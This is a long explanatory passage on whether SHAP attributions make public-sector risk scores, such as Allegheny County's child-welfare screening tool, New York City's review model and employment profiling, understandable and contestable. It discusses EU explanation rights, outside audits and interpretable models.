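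Many changes would usually have altered the result, so somebody has to choose which ones to tell the person about. Berman points out that more education may be realistic for one jobseeker and not for another, so a standard letter could easily contain useless suggestions. An interactive tool might work better, because people could ask their own questions, such as what would happen if they moved to Stockholm.

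These statements are also easy to mistake for career advice, but a licence might raise the woman's score without helping her find work. She could tick "full-time" on the form without meaning it, the kind of adjustment Allegheny County feared its own staff would make.

The age row contains no practical advice, but it might be the most important row if she wants to complain. She now knows that the agency would have accepted an otherwise identical woman of 41. That may or may not be unlawful discrimination, but it is a specific fact she can take to a lawyer.

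### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent information suggesting that her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more.

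A court in Vienna asked an expert what a company should disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a year's worth of scores calculated with the same rule so that she could check this information.

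The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a company can't avoid explaining a system just because it is complicated. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told the woman to what extent different data would have changed the result.

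The court linked these requirements to people's need to understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can give their own view of it and contest it. This is a more demanding aim than making them trust the decision.

Trade secrecy doesn't automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company or agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Other people's data matters in child protection. If a mother's SHAP list included her former partner's time in jail, the agency would be telling her about him as well as the score.

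The right can apply even when a caseworker makes the final decision, though agencies may argue otherwise. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The Swedish caseworkers seem fairly close to that situation because they could hardly overrule a refusal. The Douglas County teams seem much further from it because they mostly ignored scores they disliked, although the GDPR doesn't apply to them anyway.

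People in the EU can also ask for the personal data an agency holds about them, whether or not a decision was fully automated. The Court of Justice confirmed that this right exists partly so that people can check their data for mistakes, and that it covers profiles the organisation has created. A jobseeker could use it to get both the score and the records behind it, and might find an error that a list of SHAP attributions would not reveal.

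The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation that summer.

### Would a list of SHAP values be enough?

The Court of Justice didn't discuss SHAP, but a bare list of attributions would probably fail its tests. Such a list covers only part of the procedure, because it leaves out cut-offs and anything else that happens after the model produces its output. Many people also couldn't make sense of a figure like −0.45 on the log-odds scale. And as the driving licence example shows, people can't tell from attributions how much different data would have changed the result.

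The version of SHAP also affects what people are told. In the earlier example of a model that never uses ethnicity, the conditional version still gave ethnicity 5 points. A family given this list would think the agency had used their ethnicity to calculate the score, although the court requires an explanation of what the agency actually did. The marginal version avoids this mistake, but a list of the top six factors would still leave out other data the model used.

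SHAP could still help an agency write a better letter. The agency could use marginal attributions to choose which facts to mention, then give their recorded values in ordinary words. The letter would also have to state the cut-off and at least one change that would have led to a different result, and a national court might still require more.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. It covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the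 text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

SHAP attributions would be a poor answer to such a request. They don't describe the system's role, such as whether the caseworker saw the score before forming a view or needed permission to overrule it. They also leave out any reasons the caseworker had that weren't in the model, which in a child-protection case might include the allegation itself.

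Annex III includes AI used in employment and access to essential services, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A tool that decides who gets a place on a job programme may well qualify. A tool that screens reports of child abuse is a less obvious case, since an investigation isn't a service the family asked for.

People have formally had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Union passed in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but didn't change that date.

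The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may be hard to use in practice. The rules for classifying a system in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so an agency could argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. A jobseeker could reply that the list in Annex III already exists and that legislators chose not to postpone the right.

If an agency starts using a system before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, someone scored by an older tool might have to wait until 2030 for an explanation under Article 86.

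### What data-protection experts thought of SHAP

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawyers who specialise in the GDPR and automated decisions weren't impressed by SHAP. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire, and conducted six follow-up interviews. The experts considered an invented case about a bank that used a model to refuse loans, not a social agency.

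The experts took the role of the bank's legal adviser. Everyone saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much the model relies on each factor overall, and two of three explanations for a particular customer. The local SHAP chart showed how much each factor contributed to that customer's result. DiCE showed versions of the customer's data that would have led to a different result. LORE gave the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

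| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided | Divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

Some experts had trouble with the local SHAP charts, and one called them "too difficult for me". Several thought plain text would be clearer. One expert saw some value in the charts because customers would know where to ask further questions, and could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation.

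DiCE did slightly better on contesting a decision, which fits the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data. But one expert thought DiCE would mainly make a customer happy by showing them how to reapply successfully, and couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The woman in the invented job programme could use her age row to assess that risk, but a tool that lists only things people can change would leave that row out.

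With so few experts, a small majority may be a difference of just one or two people, so the study can't rank the methods. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand. But they had difficulty with the SHAP charts themselves, and most people who receive an automated decision would probably struggle more, since they know far less about such decisions. In an interview, one expert described the explanations as "a very good intermediate level before the final product".

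The experts judged the explanations similarly whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. State and colleagues take this to mean that the correctness of the result mattered little to the experts. It also suggests that even a specialist who reads an explanation may not notice a mistaken refusal.

### What affected people ask for

In a 2022 study by Scott and colleagues, cited by Berman, jobseekers wanted algorithmic tools to give them results they could understand and something to act on. A tool might coach people, for example by telling them that they lack training for a particular occupation. The Austrian jobseekers and counsellors who questioned Schmude and colleagues' model also wanted to know about corrections and appeals, which coaching wouldn't help with.

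Most families in contact with child protection didn't ask for the agency's attention, and they may fear losing their children. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including affected families, agency staff and service providers. They found that participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from a general distrust of the existing child-welfare system. The researchers thought that more transparency and better communication could make people more comfortable. Two of them, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped to develop Allegheny's tool, so they had some stake in that conclusion.

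If distrust of the agency is the main problem, an accurate list of factors may do little to reduce it and could make it worse. A mother who believes that the agency punishes poor families might see "receives benefits" on the list and feel that she was right.

Other people object to the scoring itself. For *Imagining New Futures beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues ran seven workshops with 35 people who had experienced the child-welfare system or worked in it. The researchers asked whether agencies should use risk scores at all, as well as how to improve them. Participants worried that the scores would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested other uses of data that would support families, and alternatives with little or no technology.

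Somebody can read every attribution correctly and still think that an agency shouldn't predict which families will lose their children, so these objections don't necessarily show a failure to understand the model. In the EU, that person can sometimes object under the GDPR to the processing of their data, although the agency can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. Families in Allegheny and Douglas counties can't use the GDPR or the AI Act, so any right to see or contest a score has to come from American law or from the county itself.

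## Whether attributions let anyone hold an agency to account

Accountability means that an agency has to answer to a body that can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences. A court can overturn a decision, a legislature can ban a tool, and an auditor can publish findings that officials have to respond to. A mother who receives a list of SHAP attributions can ask the agency about them, but she can't make it answer. A caseworker with the same list may be able to overrule one score, but usually can't change the model or the rules for using it. Attributions can therefore help hold an agency to account only if a court, auditor or legislature can use them to answer questions it would ask.

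### Six questions about a score

Somebody reviewing a disputed risk score would probably want to ask at least six questions.

| Question | What a SHAP chart shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was a recorded fact wrong? | The recorded values of the main factors, if the display prints them | The original documents and the family's own account |
| Which factors moved this score? | An attribution for each factor, measured from a chosen baseline | The model itself, rerun with different inputs |
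| Does the model treat groups unequally? | Nothing, because it covers one case | Scores, errors and decisions for each group |
| Is the predicted outcome the right one? | Nothing | The definition of the outcome, and a comparison with other measures of harm |
| Who set the threshold? | Nothing | Policy documents that give names, dates and reasons |
| Did the score change the decision? | Nothing | Records of decisions with and without the score, ideally from a randomised trial |

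A SHAP chart is most useful for seeing which factors moved a score, although the result depends on the version of SHAP and the comparison population. A reader can use it to spot an error in a record only if the error has a large attribution and the reader knows what the record should say.

An auditor who averages the attributions for each ethnic group could still miss unequal scores, as in the earlier example of a model that never reads ethnicity.

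People choose the outcome to predict and the threshold, and they make the final decision. SHAP explains only how the model calculates the score. Two agencies could produce identical SHAP charts for a family even if one investigates every family with that score and the other ignores the scores.

### What Allegheny County publishes and what its staff see

Allegheny County has published a lot about its screening tool, including an evaluation of how staff adopted it (2018), an evaluation of its impact (2019), an independent ethics review with the county's reply, and a report on methods. In *Not magic*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation, Ho and Burke mention a 241-page report on the county's website that includes pages of coded variables and statistical calculations.

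Officials elsewhere knew less about their own tools. The head of Los Angeles County's child-welfare department told Ho and Burke that the way its algorithm functioned was "beyond our expertise and experience". A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said the county didn't have the variables and weights because they were part of the developers' code. An agency can't answer for the factors in its tool without knowing what they are. A SHAP display would at least have given these officials a list, and Larimer staff had already commented on such a display in Sibyl.

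Families in Allegheny County get much less information than the public does. Ho and Burke describe Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities. The county took their baby daughter into foster care after a hospital stay for dehydration, and the couple suspected the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities. They couldn't question their score because officials wouldn't disclose it, so the county's long technical report was of little use to them.

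Screeners in Allegheny County don't always see the score. According to the county Department of Human Services' April 2024 research summary, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label when the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, and a "low-risk protocol" label when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. In both cases, the software selects "screen in" or "screen out" by default, though supervisors can change this and regularly do. For all other reports, the screener sees the score.

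None of these screens lists the factors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that screeners can look up the underlying records, which contain hundreds of items about the people in a report. They may notice a wrong entry, but they can't tell whether it affected the score. Attributions would help screeners with this, but not the investigator who later visits the family, because the county never shows investigators the score. An investigator who finds an error in a record has no way to know that it may have triggered the visit.

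### What critics found in the design

The most detailed outside audit of the tool is *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for civil rights. The county gave the researchers anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. They mostly analysed a version they called 2.1, which the county had replaced before they published.

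The ACLU researchers' clearest finding on race concerns what the county does after the model has scored each child. It gives each household a single result, based partly on the highest score of any child. For individual children's scores, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received most scores. Under the household policy, however, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children didn't explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores on average than other households of the same size.

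The audit gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk label for the whole family because of the 15-year-old. A SHAP chart for either child could be completely accurate and still not reveal this problem, because the county combines the scores after the model has run. The developers' published accuracy figures also covered individual children. When the researchers measured accuracy by household, the tool sometimes performed worse and had wider racial gaps.

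In the audit, the researchers also questioned particular factors. Among people whose records were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a history in the county's behavioural-health database scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale. The database covers public services, so a parent who pays for private therapy probably doesn't appear in it. An attribution chart could have alerted a screener to this factor, but comparing matched cases measures its effect more directly.

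To test whether the model needed such factors, the researchers retrained it without them. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later enters care above one who doesn't. Removing the data on juvenile probation lowered this chance from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing every factor recording whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits had the same small effect.

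SHAP can't show how well the county could predict risk without a particular factor, because it explains only the county's current model. A factor can have large attributions even if the model could do almost as well without it, because other factors contain much of the same information. Testing this requires retraining the model without that factor.

The case for dropping the "ever" factors is strong because they never expire and families can't change them. The jail factor applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. But dropping the "ever" factors wouldn't remove most of the racial disparity. For reports involving five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in recommended investigations fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

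### The predicted outcome and the thresholds

The first version of the tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Even an accurate attribution chart wouldn't have shown whether new reports were worth predicting, because it would only have explained how the tool predicted them.

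The tool now predicts only removal from home. The county argues that removal indicates a serious safety problem because a judge has to order it. The ACLU researchers object that removal is something the authorities do, and that the tool influences it by affecting which families the county investigates. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap* (2024), describe this as a general problem in the public sector. When an agency's past decisions shape its records, retraining a model on those records can reinforce earlier mistakes. Injuries treated in hospital would be a useful check because they depend less on the agency's choices.

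SHAP is even less able to explain the thresholds. The developers divided the scores in their test data into 20 equal groups, so a score of 18 or more means that a child's estimated risk would have been in the top 15% of reports from 2010 to 2014. Fewer than half of the children with the top score go on to enter care, so a high score is less alarming than it sounds. The rules for the high-risk and low-risk labels changed several times. The county says its leaders drove these changes, with input from frontline staff and data analysis, but a parent still can't tell from this who decided that 18 was high enough for mandatory screening.

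The developers also used a cut-off to choose which factors to put in the model. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called it "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error. They later told Ho and Burke that the footnote referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables over five years earlier. Trial and error is normal in model development, but a cut-off chosen this way can affect whether a parent's psychiatric history counts against them, and nobody outside the project had voted on it.

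### The county's reply

The county's main defence is that the tool predicts better than staff did without it. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with its ethics reviewers that not using the most accurate measure would itself raise "significant ethical issues". According to the 2024 summary, screeners who worked without the tool chose to investigate nearly 50% of the reports with the lowest risk, but turned away a quarter of those with the highest risk. "Risk" here means the tool's own estimate, so the comparison partly assumes that the tool is right.

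The county told Ho and Burke that disability data could be "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities might need additional support. These are better reasons for offering help than for opening an investigation, especially if agencies have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents.

The county cites a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8% after the county introduced the tool. The gap in removals among investigated children fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, but the randomised trial in Larimer County and a separate evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found narrower gaps.

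These results and the audit's can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether staff treated Black and white children with similar scores more equally once they had the tool, while Gerchick and colleagues asked how many households of each group the tool scored as high-risk. If biased records push up Black families' scores, staff could treat every family with a score of 19 identically and still investigate too many Black families. An oversight body would need both sets of figures, and couldn't get either from SHAP charts.

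The county didn't reply to the ACLU researchers' two requests for comment and didn't cite their audit in its 2024 summary. In that summary, the county promises to improve training, give screeners feedback on their overrides, and change how the screen presents risk, possibly by showing several scores for different outcomes. It doesn't mention showing screeners the factors behind a score.

By March 2023, the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups, according to Ho and Burke. Its lawyers could demand that the county hand over the tool's weights, the scores of disabled and non-disabled parents, and the decisions that followed.

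The best examples of how to study whether scores change decisions come from Colorado. Eiermann and colleagues used recordings to see how staff responded to particular scores, and *Better Together?* compared outcomes with and without the tool. In that trial, only the screening teams could see the score, so any effect on children must have begun in their meetings. In Allegheny County, an early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, so the tool didn't always determine the decision. But this finding can't show how many of the other decisions would have been different without the tool.

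### New York City's model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a risk model since 2018 to choose which open investigations get an extra review. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly register that city law requires, describes the model. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case gets the score of its highest-scoring child. The quality-assurance unit can review about 3,000 of the agency's roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6%, and selects those with the highest scores.

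The agency discloses different things to different people.

| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The public | The predicted outcome, the general type of data, the years of training data and how the agency uses the ranking |
| Families and their lawyers | Nothing about whether the model flagged their case |
| Investigators | No score, and no notice that the model flagged the case |
| Quality-assurance reviewers | Which cases to review, but not the scores |
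| Journalists | An internal technical audit, after a public records request |

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) that the model used 279 factors, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, and the number and length of calls about a child. Several lawyers and parents first heard about the model from The Markup's reporter. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said nothing in the case files it receives suggests the agency uses such a tool.

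Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the agency sees no need for public oversight because the model only prioritises cases for staff to review. This argument has some merit, since reviewers who never see a score can't simply defer to it, and the model doesn't decide whether a child goes into care. But the extra review matters to a family because a senior specialist may direct investigators to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers when they might not have done so otherwise. Parents can't challenge the reason for this attention if they don't know it exists.

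The internal audit covers several questions that SHAP can't answer. It found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's old criteria did, such as whether a child was under one, but also that serious harm is so rare that the model's predictions about the selected cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The model didn't use race, but according to the audit, variables such as geography might act as partial proxies for it. Defector also reports that the audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributed partly to real differences and partly to bias. An overseer needs this kind of evidence, but the public got it only because a journalist asked for it.

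The audit may also be out of date, because the model it examined was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation reports that the agency has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The office says the inputs are the agency's own data on past and current child-welfare involvement, but it doesn't list the factors. An outsider can't tell whether neighbourhood or call length still affects the score, or whether the retrained model is more accurate.

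The agency told The Markup that it hasn't studied how the extra review affects cases, including whether more children enter care, and that designing an experiment to find out wouldn't be feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because the unit can review only 6% of investigations and so some families just miss selection. The agency could compare them with families who were only just selected, or choose at random among cases near the cut-off.

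Attributions might help with another of the agency's models, which is used before a planning meeting to rank families receiving support services. According to the register, the model should give staff "data-driven insight into factors associated with elevated likelihood" of future allegations. But the only output the register mentions is a ranked list of cases. If staff get nothing else, they know which families the model ranks as high-risk, but not why.

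### Attributions as a tool for auditors

An auditor checking every factor in 100 New York cases under the 279-factor model would have to verify 27,900 facts. Checking only the factors with the three largest attributions in each case would reduce that to 300. If several families had high scores because of a parent's jail record, the auditor could compare the entries with court documents and might find that the agency had merged the records of people with the same name. Checking some facts at random as well would help catch mistakes in factors with small attributions.

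Attributions could also draw attention to factors that make little sense. If call length often appeared near the top of New York's charts, a reviewer could ask for an explanation, since a long call might mean that the caller had a lot of evidence or only that they needed an interpreter. The agency would then have to defend the factor or remove it. Publishing the full list of 279 factors would also expose it, but attributions would help reviewers decide which to ask about first.

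These uses assume that whoever produces the attributions wants the auditor to find problems. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is often false. It calls a situation cooperative if the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, as when developers are looking for a bug. A situation is adversarial if their interests conflict, as when a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination. The applicant may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

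As earlier sections explained, the same score can have several technically correct sets of attributions, and no fact about the model makes one of them the true explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can pick the set that suits it and that outsiders cannot detect this. A model's owner can even produce attributions that conceal discrimination.

Testing the explanation doesn't solve the problem. An outsider with only the score and the chart can at best check that the two are consistent. Checking more requires access to the model, and an outsider with that access would do better to test the model's decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of individual decisions are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial situations. They say that a society unwilling to trust the model owner's discretion should forbid complex models and require ones that are readable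 or otherwise constrained.

Child protection involves both cooperation and conflict. A screener and the analysts who maintain the model both want to catch a wrong record, so attributions could help them work together. A parent fighting to get a child back is in conflict with the agency, and the agency's choice of chart shouldn't settle any part of their dispute. Showing the parent more material could even create misplaced trust in the model. In the bar-exam experiment, accurate but selective information made volunteers trust a discriminatory model more.

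Bordt and colleagues' conclusion goes too far if it covers an auditor who can run the model. That auditor can choose which versions of SHAP and which comparison populations to try, and use the results to decide what to investigate, so the owner no longer controls the explanation. Allegheny County's critics had something close to this access, and they got their results by comparing matched cases, retraining the model and counting households, without relying on attributions the county had chosen.

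### The AI Act's rules for agencies

Some laws require an agency or its supplier to provide more than an explanation of a score. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Bordt and colleagues concluded that a very similarly worded draft required transparency about how a system works, but arguably not an explanation of each result. SHAP charts might help a supplier meet this duty, but the Act doesn't specifically require them.

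Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, the agency must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. Swedish caseworkers who could hardly ever overrule a refusal would probably not have had enough authority, even with ten factors on their screens.

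For the uses listed in Annex III, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, but public authorities can take until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act therefore gives overseers little immediate help with those systems.

### Registers and impact assessments

People can learn from a public register that a tool exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it. New York's 2025 register lists 86 tools from 19 agencies, up from 55 the year before. An agency has to report a tool if it analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps to make decisions, and materially affects the public. The resulting list includes very different tools, such as the model that selects families for extra review, Zoom's automatic captions and photo-editing software.

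The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation held four feedback sessions in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people. It then asked agencies for more detail about their data and suppliers, and asked how independently each tool operates. These additions are useful, but an overseer would learn more from a list of factors, error rates for different groups, and the date and results of the latest audit.

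The register may also be missing tools. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, who audits public bodies in New York, found in a 2026 follow-up that the city had made progress on oversight but still had no complete inventory of its AI tools (City & State, 2026). The comptroller can question agencies and publish a judgement on them, as his office also did in 2023, so an audit holds agencies to account more strongly than a register they fill in themselves.

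An impact assessment examines a tool's likely effects before an agency uses it. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to carry one out for most high-risk systems, also from December 2027. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They could also use the assessment to question the choice of outcome and threshold while both are still fairly easy to change.

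New York's city council passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act in November 2025. According to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025), it creates an office to audit and regulate agencies' tools and investigate complaints from the public, and sets citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation. The office must publish a list of the systems it has assessed before launch. The list would show that a system was assessed, but a parent would need the findings to know whether the office had looked at, say, the use of neighbourhood as a factor.

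### A court ruling on automated benefits checks

A South African case shows how a court can hold a government to account for an automated system as a whole. In 2020 the government introduced a monthly grant, now worth 370 rand (about $23), for people with no income and no other grant. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online, through a system that checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

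One of the checks treated any bank deposit as income, even if it was a loan or money that the applicant was holding for somebody else. People could appeal against a refusal, but only online. In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began a legal challenge to the process, arguing that it irrationally and unfairly denied the grant to millions of people entitled to it.

The High Court agreed in January 2025. It declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

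The system checked people's eligibility and didn't score their risk, so the ruling isn't directly about models like Allegheny's. But an attribution would have achieved little. A chart showing "bank deposit received" as the main reason for a refusal would have been correct, and it might have helped an applicant explain that the money was a loan, but the rule would still have counted the loan as income. The court could strike down that rule. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

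## Models simple enough to be read directly

The South African court could strike down the rule on bank deposits because anyone could see what the rule was. A risk model can be equally open if its developers keep it simple enough for people to see how it reached a score without SHAP. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and public bodies should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

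### Rudin's argument

The argument for simple models depends most on accuracy, because an agency might reasonably accept a black box that predicted much better. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, yet a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate.

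Readable models can also help developers improve their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can never match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which cases those are. This is a good objection to methods like LIME, which fit a second, simpler model, but it is weaker against SHAP, whose attributions always add up to the score.

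SHAP is more vulnerable to another of Rudin's complaints, that an explanation can leave out too much to show what the model is doing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can give a factor the same attribution in two models that respond very differently when that factor changes.

An explanation can also include a factor that the model never used. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Conditional SHAP can mislead in the same way, as in the earlier example of a model that does not use ethnicity.

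COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know that it is left out. Douglas County's caseworkers had a similar problem. A readable model would show people who use the score which factors were missing, but so would a plain list of the factors included.

Long forms also lead to mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. This is an argument for using few factors rather than for readability, since a model with few factors can still be hard to read.

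Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem might need a black box but hasn't come across such a problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that developers should always try to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box. This requirement is easier to defend than a ban on black boxes, because an agency that tried and failed would at least know how much accuracy it would lose by using the interpretable model.

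### One jobseeker, three readable models

In a hypothetical case, an employment agency wants to estimate a jobseeker's risk of being out of work for a year. She is 52, has been unemployed twice before and has no vocational qualification.

The simplest option is a points table.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 1 |
| Aged 50 or over | 3 |
| Each past spell of unemployment, up to three | 1 |
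| No vocational qualification | 2 |

She gets 3 + 2 + 2, or 7 points out of 8. The agency looks up what share of past jobseekers with 7 points were out of work for a year, which might be 40%. She can check the sum in her head, and if one of the spells was really parental leave, she knows she should have 6 points. The drawback is that the score jumps suddenly, so at 49 she would have had two points fewer.

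A sparse regression is a linear model with only a few factors. Developers can use LASSO, as in Colorado, to cut a longer list down. Suppose three remain:

log-odds = −3.6 + (0.04 × age) + (0.3 × past spells) + 0.5 if the person has no qualification

Her log-odds are −3.6 + 2.08 + 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.42, which is a risk of 40%. The risk no longer jumps at age 50, but each extra year adds the same 0.04 to the log-odds whether somebody is turning 26 or 56.

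An explainable boosting machine replaces these straight lines with curves. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, describes it as a sum of one function for each factor and further functions for some pairs of factors:

log-odds = β + Σ f(i) + Σ f(i, j)

β is a constant, f(i) is what the curve for factor i adds at this person's value, and f(i, j) is what the pair of factors i and j adds. The software fits the curves by boosting, which adds many small corrections, each aimed at the remaining errors.

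Suppose the age curve is almost flat up to 45 and then climbs steeply. The jobseeker's score might look like this.

| Part of the model | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.5 |
| Age 52 | +0.6 |
| Two past spells | +0.2 |
| No qualification | +0.3 |
| Age 52 combined with no qualification | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.2 |

The total risk is 45%. Without the last item it would be 40%, so in this model, lacking a qualification raises the risk more at her age.

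### When the attribution is the model's own calculation

Developers can centre each curve by shifting it up or down until its average over the training population is zero, then adjusting the constant to compensate. For example, if a quarter of jobseekers have no qualification, that group might get +0.3 and everyone else −0.1.

Now leave out the pair of factors and calculate marginal SHAP values for the log-odds. Each unknown factor contributes the average of its curve over the population, which is zero, so only the known factors count:

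v(S) = β + the sum of f(i) for every factor i in S

Adding factor i therefore changes the expected output by f(i), whatever else is known, so the average in Shapley's formula is simply f(i):

φ(i) = f(i)

For the jobseeker, age moves the log-odds from −1.5 to −0.9 if it is added first and from −1.0 to −0.4 if it is added last. It adds 0.6 either way, so its attribution is 0.6. The model uses this number to calculate the score, and anyone with the age curve can look it up without running SHAP. The shortcut for linear models is the same result with a straight line in place of the curve.

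The match depends on the comparison population. If the agency compared her only with jobseekers over 50, her age attribution would be smaller, because most of them would also have high values on the age curve. Anyone with the curve and the ages of the comparison group could recalculate the attribution, so the agency would find it hard to use its choice of group to obscure the effect of age.

When the pair term is put back, the SHAP values no longer exactly match the model's own list, because SHAP has to divide the extra 0.2 between age and the missing qualification. If the pair term's values average zero over each factor while the other is held fixed, each factor gets 0.1, making the attributions 0.7 and 0.4. The model's own list is more informative because it shows the combined effect as a separate item.

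### What a readable model costs in accuracy

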